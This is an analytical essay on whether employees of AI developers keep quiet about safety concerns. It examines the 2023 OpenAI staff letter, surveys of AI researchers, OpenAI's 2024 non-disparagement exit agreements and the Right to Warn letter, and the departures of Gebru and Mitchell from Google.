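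Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, did not sign the letter, and he too described pressure to do so. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that he still agreed that the board should resign. He objected to the letter partly because it did not ask for the new board to be independent, so his missing signature did not mean that he supported the existing board. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, and thezvi suggests that his refusal to sign may have counted against him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said the company told him he was fired for raising those concerns. OpenAI also alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denies.

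Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the deal was at risk if Altman did not return, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without him. This doesn't make the letter an Abilene paradox, because an employee who signed to save the share sale still wanted the outcome that the letter demanded, even if they did not much care who ran the company.

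Other evidence suggests that many signers meant what they said. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, both leading researchers on OpenAI's models, quit, which was a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. SemiAnalysis reported that most employees publicly posted their support for Altman and Brockman on the Saturday night. These posts are weaker evidence than the resignations because employees with doubts might have felt pressure to join in. The posts would also have made any remaining doubters feel more alone.

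Many employees may have supported Altman sincerely but without knowing much about the board's reasons. SemiAnalysis notes that the board had not explained its decision even internally. Fortune reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Employees who would have sided with the board over a safety concern therefore had little reason to do so.

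The threat to join Microsoft looks more like a trip to Abilene than the demand for Altman's return does. A current employee quoted by Wccftech said that no one wanted to work at Microsoft. The company had promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally, and another employee doubted that it would compensate them for their lost equity. But a group can threaten to do something it doesn't want to do to avoid having to do it. Employees never had to carry out the threat because Altman returned. If the board had refused to give way, they might have followed each other to Microsoft, each thinking that the others wanted to go.

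A mixture of sincere support, financial interest and pressure therefore explains the letter better than an Abilene paradox does. An anonymous poll that weekend could have shown how many of the 700 would have signed if nobody could see their names.

### A disputed release of GPT-4

Decisions to release models are closer to what Harvey had in mind, but the details seldom become public. In one disputed case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to its search engine Bing without testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this.

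If those employees were right, the release went ahead because someone bypassed the usual checks. That would be a serious safety failure, but not an Abilene paradox unless the people who authorized the release had privately wanted to wait. Kokotajlo's complaint doesn't show how many employees were worried at the time, or whether they knew of each other's worries.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The board was mistaken about the committee's views because of what Altman had told it, rather than because the committee's members had hidden their doubts from each other.

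The committee's papers could help show whether anything like an Abilene paradox took place. Harvey's conditions would be met if the members privately opposed the one enhancement they approved and each thought the others wanted it. If they refused the other two, that would suggest that at least some of them were willing to say no, but they may not have considered those two yet.

### Why a race between companies is different

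The leaders of several AI developers might all prefer a slower pace and still keep racing. This resembles the Abilene paradox because everyone ends up with something they did not want, but it can happen even when the leaders understand each other's preferences.

Suppose two companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. Racing earns a company one more point whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). Both companies therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred to slow down together and get 3.

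Honesty would solve an Abilene paradox but not this problem. If anyone in Harvey's family had admitted wanting to stay at home, the others would probably have agreed with relief. Harvey found that once people in an organization confronted such a misunderstanding, the solution could be "almost absurdly quick and simple". But if two chief executives publicly said they would prefer a slower pace, each would still gain by racing. They would need an agreement that changed their incentives, for instance by penalizing a company that broke it, and a way to check that both were complying.

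Talking could help more if racing alone earned 2 points instead of 4. Each company would then do best to slow down as long as it expected its rival to do the same, and a public promise might be enough if the rival believed it. The leaders would still have a coordination problem, because each would need to predict what the other would do as well as know what the other wanted.

An employee may want every AI developer to slow down but still want their own company to release its next model on time, because they expect a less careful rival to release one anyway. If pollsters asked only whether AI development was moving too fast, this employee would say yes, and a later release might then look as though staff had gone along with something they opposed. To detect an Abilene paradox, pollsters would also have to ask whether the company should wait even if its rivals did not.

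## What surveys of AI staff and researchers show

Outside pollsters have no complete list of AI developers' employees, so they cannot draw a random sample. They either ask employees to volunteer to respond or survey AI researchers in general, most of whom work elsewhere.

### Staff who came forward

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has interviewed current and former staff of leading developers. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, which asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, many employees did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Employees also suspected that a report would achieve nothing.

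AIWI does not say in its appeal how many people it interviewed, how it found them or what it asked them. Employees who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' organization probably trust their employer less than their colleagues do. The interviews are good evidence that some staff feel this way, but they don't show how many.

AIWI also runs an anonymous online survey, developed with Coventry University, for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. AIWI promises a report but does not appear to have published one as of late October 2026.

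Protecting respondents makes it harder to verify them. They do not have to name their employer, so AIWI asks about details that only insiders should know and looks for inconsistent answers. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but the same page promises not to collect any, and a nervous employee might notice the contradiction. If many respondents do not name their employer, the results will not show how widely staff at any one company share a concern.

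In a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial agency, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*), and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

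"AI workers" could include people at any company that builds AI products, so 82% is not an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. To generalize from it, one would need to know how many people answered and how the agency found them. The figure also covers very different kinds of silence. An engineer who once kept quiet about exaggerated accuracy figures in a sales demo counts the same as one who hid a worry about a dangerous model, and so does someone who spoke up nine times and kept quiet once.

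Movchan's figure of 82% is close to the 85% from Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin's 2003 interviews with employees. The two groups answered different questions, but Movchan's figure gives no reason to think that AI workers keep quiet more often than other employees do.

The reasons that Movchan's respondents gave are more informative. If only the silent answered that question, each of the two fears affected about a third of everyone surveyed. Either fear could keep someone quiet even if they knew that most colleagues agreed with them. Unlike fear of one's own manager, fear of an industry blacklist would not go away if the person moved to a competitor. But the agency counted only silence that felt professionally risky, so it may have missed people who kept quiet because they thought speaking was useless or assumed that a colleague would do it.

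Some staff have spoken on camera under their own names. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade has published 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

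Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who give these interviews resemble Noelle-Neumann's hard core, who speak out regardless of what they think others believe, so their views are a poor guide to what their quieter colleagues think.

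The Institute for Classical Dialogue has invited junior staff at AI safety organizations, such as METR and Redwood, to answer a four-minute survey about self-censorship. These organizations study or test AI models and are not AI developers. The institute states in the invitation that rank is the strongest predictor of whether employees speak up, which may influence respondents' answers.

### How much concern there is to keep quiet about

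People can only be silent about concerns that they have. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an early survey of 524 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, found that a strong majority thought safety research should be a priority. However, researchers risk little by saying this, and it doesn't imply that they doubt their own employers. The same researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies.

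*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that let people name their own worries. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from about 165,000 who had written AI papers posted online since 2020. The team received 4,260 usable responses, and 3,718 of the respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

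Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or job losses (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the AI safety field, which in their view has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of immediate ones.

The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the sorting, and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Her full list has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk (3.4%), these add up to 12%, but the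 combined share could be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories.

Safety concerns also include risks short of extinction, such as an employee's belief that their company's new model will help criminals. Only 1.4% of those who answered the UCL question said nothing worried them, though some of the 542 other people who left it blank may also have had no worries. But a researcher who worries about criminals using AI may have no complaint about their own employer, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

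In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found what looks like far more concern about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety program. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

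Wording explains much of the gap between 77% and 3%. Field's respondents could agree with as many statements as they liked, whereas UCL's had to pick a single worry. People can also agree that researchers should be concerned about a risk without thinking the risk is large. In Field's survey, 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone responded to both statements, at least 20% would have agreed with both.

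Polls that ask different questions about extinction can get very different results from people with the same opinions. For example, 100 researchers might all think that AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If misinformation worries them more because it is already happening, none of them would name extinction in the UCL survey, but all 100 might agree with Field's statement. If a third poll asked for the probability of extinction, they would all say 10%.

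AI Impacts, which regularly surveys AI researchers, asks them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered in the December 2024 survey, giving a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

This approach has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement whose supporters have campaigned on existential risk, and that some researchers suspect the funding influenced its questions. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for a probability hides their uncertainty and the variety of their views. Their own question avoids suggesting a danger to people, but it doesn't record respondents' second or third worries.

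The mix of respondents probably explains less of the gap. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's sample. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed too. Low response rates are a more serious problem. About nine in ten of the people contacted for each of these surveys never responded, and UCL got usable responses from only 4% of those it emailed. People who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it, or busy staff at AI developers may be less likely to reply.

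None of the three surveys gives a reliable figure for AI developers. Only 23% of UCL's respondents worked in industry or government, and Field's sample included fewer than 20 people from industry. Karanam found that researchers in industry and universities named existential risk at about the same rate, but "industry" includes many companies that do not train the most capable models. Field's industry respondents, on average, leaned toward agreeing both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them.

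Opinions may also have changed since 2024, but comparing the two later surveys with the earlier ones cannot show a trend because their questions and respondents differ too much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey that the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026 among 103 authors of AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI to have a good effect in the long run. In Movchan's survey, 72% said they would support a pause in work on AI capabilities.

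### What staff think their colleagues believe

All these figures describe what respondents themselves thought or did. To detect a spiral of silence, pollsters would also have to ask staff what they think their colleagues believe. AIWI does not list this among its survey topics.

The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) draws on accounts from a dozen employees of AI companies. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, an employee wrote in a group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying." People in the chat evidently knew that others shared their worries, so they did not each wrongly believe they were alone. But worried people may have sought each other out there, and "all" could mean a dozen people or several hundred. The chat's members may even have overestimated how many colleagues outside it agreed with them.

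The two-question poll imagined earlier could measure such errors. At a single company, pollsters might ask:

1. In the past year, has this company released a model without testing it enough for dangerous capabilities? (Yes, no, or I can't tell)
2. Out of every 100 people who answer this poll, how many do you think will say yes to question 1?

The first question is about a particular practice because people can worry about AI in general without objecting to anything their employer does. Respondents can also say that they lack the information. The second question is about how colleagues will answer the first, rather than what they privately believe, so the guesses can be checked against the poll's own results. If 50% say yes and the average guess is 30%, staff have underestimated the concern by 20 percentage points.

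Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average guess. Suppose 50% of staff say yes, but the 100 people on safety teams guess 80% and the 300 on product teams guess 40%. The average guess is 50%, although everyone is wrong. Pollsters should therefore report guesses separately for different parts of the company, leaving out teams too small to keep individuals anonymous.

People with no idea what their colleagues think may also choose a number near the middle. If 80% of staff had a concern and everyone guessed 50%, the poll would show a 30-point underestimate unrelated to silence. Pollsters could check for this by adding a pair of questions about something equally common but harmless, such as wanting a quieter office. If staff underestimated that by as much, poor guessing would be enough to explain the result.

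The poll would need a far higher response rate than the surveys of researchers achieved. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 100 of them respond, and 50 say yes. The share of all staff who would say yes could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If 900 respond and 450 say yes, the share must be between 45% and 55%. A low response rate could also make accurate guesses look wrong. Staff might correctly think that 30% of their colleagues are concerned, but if concerned people were more willing to respond, the poll might find 50%.

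An AI developer could send the poll to all its staff, but they might not trust the developer with their answers. AIWI might find it easier to win their trust, but it has to rely on people finding its survey. A university could both reach all staff and win their trust if the developer emailed everyone a link and agreed to receive only the totals.

The two questions would measure misjudgment but not silence. To measure silence, pollsters could ask those who said yes whether they had raised their concern with anyone at the company who could act on it. They could then compare concerned staff who thought they had little support with those who thought they had a lot. If both groups had spoken up about equally often, the belief that they had little support was probably not what kept people quiet.

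## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and the Right to Warn letter

Surveys of AI staff rely on employees' own accounts of their silence. For former OpenAI employees there is also written evidence, because the company's exit papers became public in May 2024. Since at least 2017, OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticize the company. From 2019, it also told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

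### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in share-like units, which they earned in stages. People in the technology industry usually regard vested equity, the part an employee has already earned, as the employee's own. To keep it, someone leaving OpenAI had to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company and making several other promises. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main promises from documents that the news site Vox had published.

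Signers agreed not to make derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date, and anyone who broke it was liable for OpenAI's damages with no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have bankrupted its author. Signers also agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors. The LessWrong post originally described this as a ban on anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only prohibited stealing business relationships, and the post now says he may be right.

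In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week to study them, and a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity.

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that he would be unable to sell it. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so its staff depended on tender offers, occasional sales in which the company lets employees turn some of their equity into cash. The new papers excluded anyone who did not sign from all future tender offers. He would still have owned his equity, but he might never have received any money for it.

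Later sales show how much that exclusion could cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, or up to $11 million each on average.

Vox also obtained the incorporation documents of the company that held the staff's equity. These gave OpenAI sole discretion to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and to choose who could take part in tender offers.

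### The clause that hid the agreement

Signers also promised to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". The blogger Simon Willison quoted Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, as writing that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it.

This clause matters most for how silence spreads. People can discount former staff's silence if they know that those staff have promised not to criticize OpenAI. Otherwise, they would naturally conclude that the staff had little to complain about.

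Suppose that 100 people have left a company and 60 of them have a safety concern about it. Nine in ten have signed the exit agreement, regardless of their views, and only those who did not sign speak freely, so the public hears 6 critics. Anyone who knew that a tenth of leavers had not signed could divide 6 by 0.1 and get 60, while anyone unaware of the agreement would count only 6 critics among the 100. In practice, the correction would be less accurate, because people with serious concerns have more reason to refuse to sign. If they refuse more often than others do, dividing by 0.1 gives too high a figure.

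Under the clause, a signer also could not ask a former colleague whether they had signed, or propose that they challenge the terms together, without breaking the agreement. Many current employees did not know the agreement existed, so they could easily misread their former colleagues' silence. William Saunders, a research engineer on a safety team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people online asked him why, which left them to guess whether he was unable to explain or preferred not to.

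The exit agreements were not a spiral of silence, because a contract keeps people quiet whatever they believe about their colleagues' opinions. But the agreements could have started one if staff took former employees' silence to mean that few people shared their concerns. Nobody measured what OpenAI's staff believed about one another before May 2024, so there is no way to tell whether this happened.

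### Kokotajlo's refusal and the releases

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and told his team in an email that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

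He then refused to sign the exit papers. He estimated that this put about $1.7 million of his equity at risk, while a 2026 case review by AIWI puts the figure at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He explained online that he wanted to remain free to criticize the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, but he was one of the few people who could mention the exit agreement without breaking it, because he had not signed it.

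Vox published its first report on May 17, and Altman apologized the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Vox then published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days or lose the units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman and Kwon may not have read the papers closely before signing them, but someone at OpenAI was evidently enforcing the deadlines.

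OpenAI's statement that it had never taken back vested equity may well be true, but it is a poor measure of how much pressure people were under, because the company has no need to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs the exit agreement.

On May 22, Altman, Kwon and other executives answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the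 releases covered a majority of past employees and that OpenAI also informed current staff. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the policy.

Outsiders still struggled to find out who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. It invited former staff to say publicly if the terms did not bind them. The idea came from "warrant canaries", which are statements that a company has never received a secret government order for its users' data. If the company later removes the statement, readers can infer that it has received one. Similarly, each former employee who declared themselves free would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound.

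But a person might fail to reply for many reasons. One former employee who did reply had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and had received an email lifting the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release would have revealed the agreement, so the former employee had to ask the company for permission. Emails to people who left later were broader, and said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. The figure of five was thus a count of public statements and probably far below the number of people released, although AIWI repeated it in 2026.

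### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after the releases, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that while governments lacked effective oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold these companies accountable, but broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

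The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, enforce no existing one, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
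4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding because it would sometimes protect people who break a confidentiality agreement. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to remain free to raise concerns publicly until there was one.

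| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The named signers included Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. None of the signers worked at Anthropic, Meta or xAI at the time, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had previously worked at Anthropic.

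All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. Kokotajlo, who helped organize the group, said that the current staff feared retaliation. The exit agreement cannot explain their caution, because they had not left and signed it, and OpenAI had by then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. They may have feared dismissal, exclusion from tender offers or trouble with colleagues. Nanda signed by name while employed at Google DeepMind, which might mean that he had less to fear there, but one person's choice is not enough to compare the two companies.

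The anonymous signatures don't show how many others at OpenAI agreed, because nobody outside the Right to Warn group knows how many employees its organizers approached. Four signatures would suggest strong support if they asked five people, but very little support, or a great deal of fear, if they asked 200. The four signers were at most about 0.5% of the company's staff, whereas nearly everyone had signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but that letter circulated throughout the company during a public crisis.

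The four current OpenAI employees who signed the joint letter knew that some people shared their concern, but they could not safely tell colleagues this. Someone at OpenAI who read the letter learned that four current employees supported it, but not who they were or whether any of them worked on the reader's team.

The letter made few specific allegations. Platformer warned readers not to expect anything jaw-dropping from the group. The lack of detail may be due to confidentiality agreements, which the letter says blocked the signers from voicing their concerns, or the signers may have had only general worries. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous integrity hotline.

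### How much silence the agreements explain

OpenAI's exit documents show the pressure on departing employees more clearly than any survey could, because they put the threat in writing. Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. But the documents do not show how many signers had a safety concern, or how many of those would have spoken about it without the agreement.

One former employee who signed, and who now works at the testing organization METR, doubted that the money had mattered. This person could not recall ever considering the financial penalties when deciding what to say, and had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because the person wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that AI developers would trust them with confidential information. Three other pressures seemed stronger. Confidentiality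 agreements ruled out criticism based on anything seen inside the company. AI developers could also retaliate informally, for instance by collaborating less on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. And researchers often preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

The METR employee had already sold their OpenAI equity, so other signers may have felt more threatened, especially those whose savings were mostly in it. Still, the employee's testimony fits what happened after the releases. If the ban on criticism had been the main reason hundreds of people stayed quiet, many of them should have spoken once OpenAI lifted it. Seven former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter, about 1% of the 500 or more who might have been bound. This is weak evidence, because the letter came out very soon after the releases, confidentiality agreements still applied,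 and some former staff may have preferred to speak separately. Many may have had nothing critical to say.

The exit agreements are weaker evidence of silence among current staff, most of whom learned of them from the press. Staff then questioned executives about the agreements in a meeting, so they were not silent on at least this subject. Speaking up was easier because everyone there knew that the others had heard the news, and many had equity of their own at stake. Employees worried about a model's dangers seldom have both advantages. They may be the first to raise the concern, and colleagues who agree may lose money.

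Staff who worked on long-term AI safety continued to leave. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 remained. Kokotajlo said that the departures were not coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". People might leave one at a time because each thinks they are alone in their concerns, but "giving up" sounds more like people who know that their colleagues agree and no longer expect the company to listen.

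### Other developers and later terms

In 2024, a LessWrong user claimed that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements, which offer a payment to some departing staff, and in some contracts outside the United States. He added that Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1 and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

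A person who refuses a severance agreement gives up a payment they have not yet earned, often worth weeks or months of salary, while departing OpenAI employees risked losing years of pay they had already earned. But the secrecy was similar. McCandlish first said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. A former employee who had signed one on leaving in mid-2022 replied that it explicitly forbade any mention of its existence. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, reports that at least one employee tried and failed to change the terms.

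The number of people who signed such agreements at Anthropic is unknown. One person who left in June 2023 said the company had never offered them one, so it did not ask everyone. There is even less public evidence about the other developers. One former OpenAI employee described a time-limited agreement with Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, not to recruit Alphabet's staff, and considered this far more normal than OpenAI's terms.

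OpenAI has since replaced the units its old threats applied to. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) says that the company converted them into standard equity in October 2025 and began granting ordinary restricted stock units in January 2026. Former employees took part in the October 2025 sale, so leaving did not by itself exclude people, but this does not establish that OpenAI would treat a public critic the same way. In May 2024, the company told Vox only that former employees could sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

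OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements after it ended its ban on criticism. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) said these agreements still prohibited current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures such as reports to government agencies. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them at OpenAI, in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns to journalists anonymously, so their colleagues could not tell who had spoken.

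On October 1, 2026, Riley (2026) reported a new round of dismissals at the company in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) commented that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A former employee whom OpenAI released from non-disparagement terms in 2024 can call the company reckless, but may still be unable to describe the test result or meeting that led them to think so.

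## The departures from Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–2021

At Google, researchers and managers clashed over what staff could publish. In November 2020, an executive ordered Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Gebru's employment ended about two weeks later, and Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021.

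The team had about a dozen members and belonged to Google Brain, an AI lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. It studied harms such as bias against women and Black people rather than the danger of losing control of AI.

### The paper and the order to withdraw it

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reviewed earlier research and contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes an early draft, which had 128 references and made four main criticisms. The first was that training large models used a lot of energy and favored rich organizations. The second was that the training text was too vast for anyone to check it properly for racist and abusive language. The third was that companies were putting research effort into models that imitated language instead of trying to build ones that understood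 it. The fourth was that the imitation was good enough to deceive people. One such model already helped run Google's search engine, so the company had money at stake.

Gebru was open about the project. Simonite (*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, 2021) reports that she told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email in which she told colleagues that she had informed the public relations and policy teams before she began writing and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment.

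In November, Megan Kacholia, Gebru's manager's manager, called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia gave her about a week to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several teammates. According to Gebru, Kacholia was vague about the objections and did not say who had raised them. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, received a list of criticisms with instructions to read it to her but not send it. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper, and Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she would comply.

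On December 1, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was ready. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies. In that email, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged recipients to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody would act on them. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day, writing, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

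### Two accounts of Gebru's exit

Google says Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired. The emails support part of each account. She had set conditions for staying, which Google refused. But she had proposed to leave later, and Google ended her employment immediately, citing what she had written to colleagues. Under either account, staff could conclude that criticizing the company on an internal list was dangerous.

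Dean gave Google's account of the paper in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared it a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

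AIWI says that Gebru had her manager's approval before executives intervened. This is compatible with Dean's account, since a manager can approve a paper that arrives late. But the lateness explains the order to withdraw the paper only if Google treated other late papers the same way. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team, disputed that it did, in one of two resignation letters published together (Hanna and Baker (2022), in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*). She cited a staff group's claim that nearly half of papers were approved within a day of their deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

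According to MIT Technology Review, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did mention some of the research on efficiency and bias in its draft form, but argued that this research was not enough. The conference later accepted the paper, so outside reviewers thought it good enough to publish. Their acceptance does not settle Dean's complaint that the draft cited an energy figure that was wrong by a factor of nearly 100.

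### The rules on sensitive topics

In June 2020, months before the dispute, Google began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain topics, according to employees quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The dozens of topics included China, the oil industry, face analysis and bias in Google's own services. The reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process.

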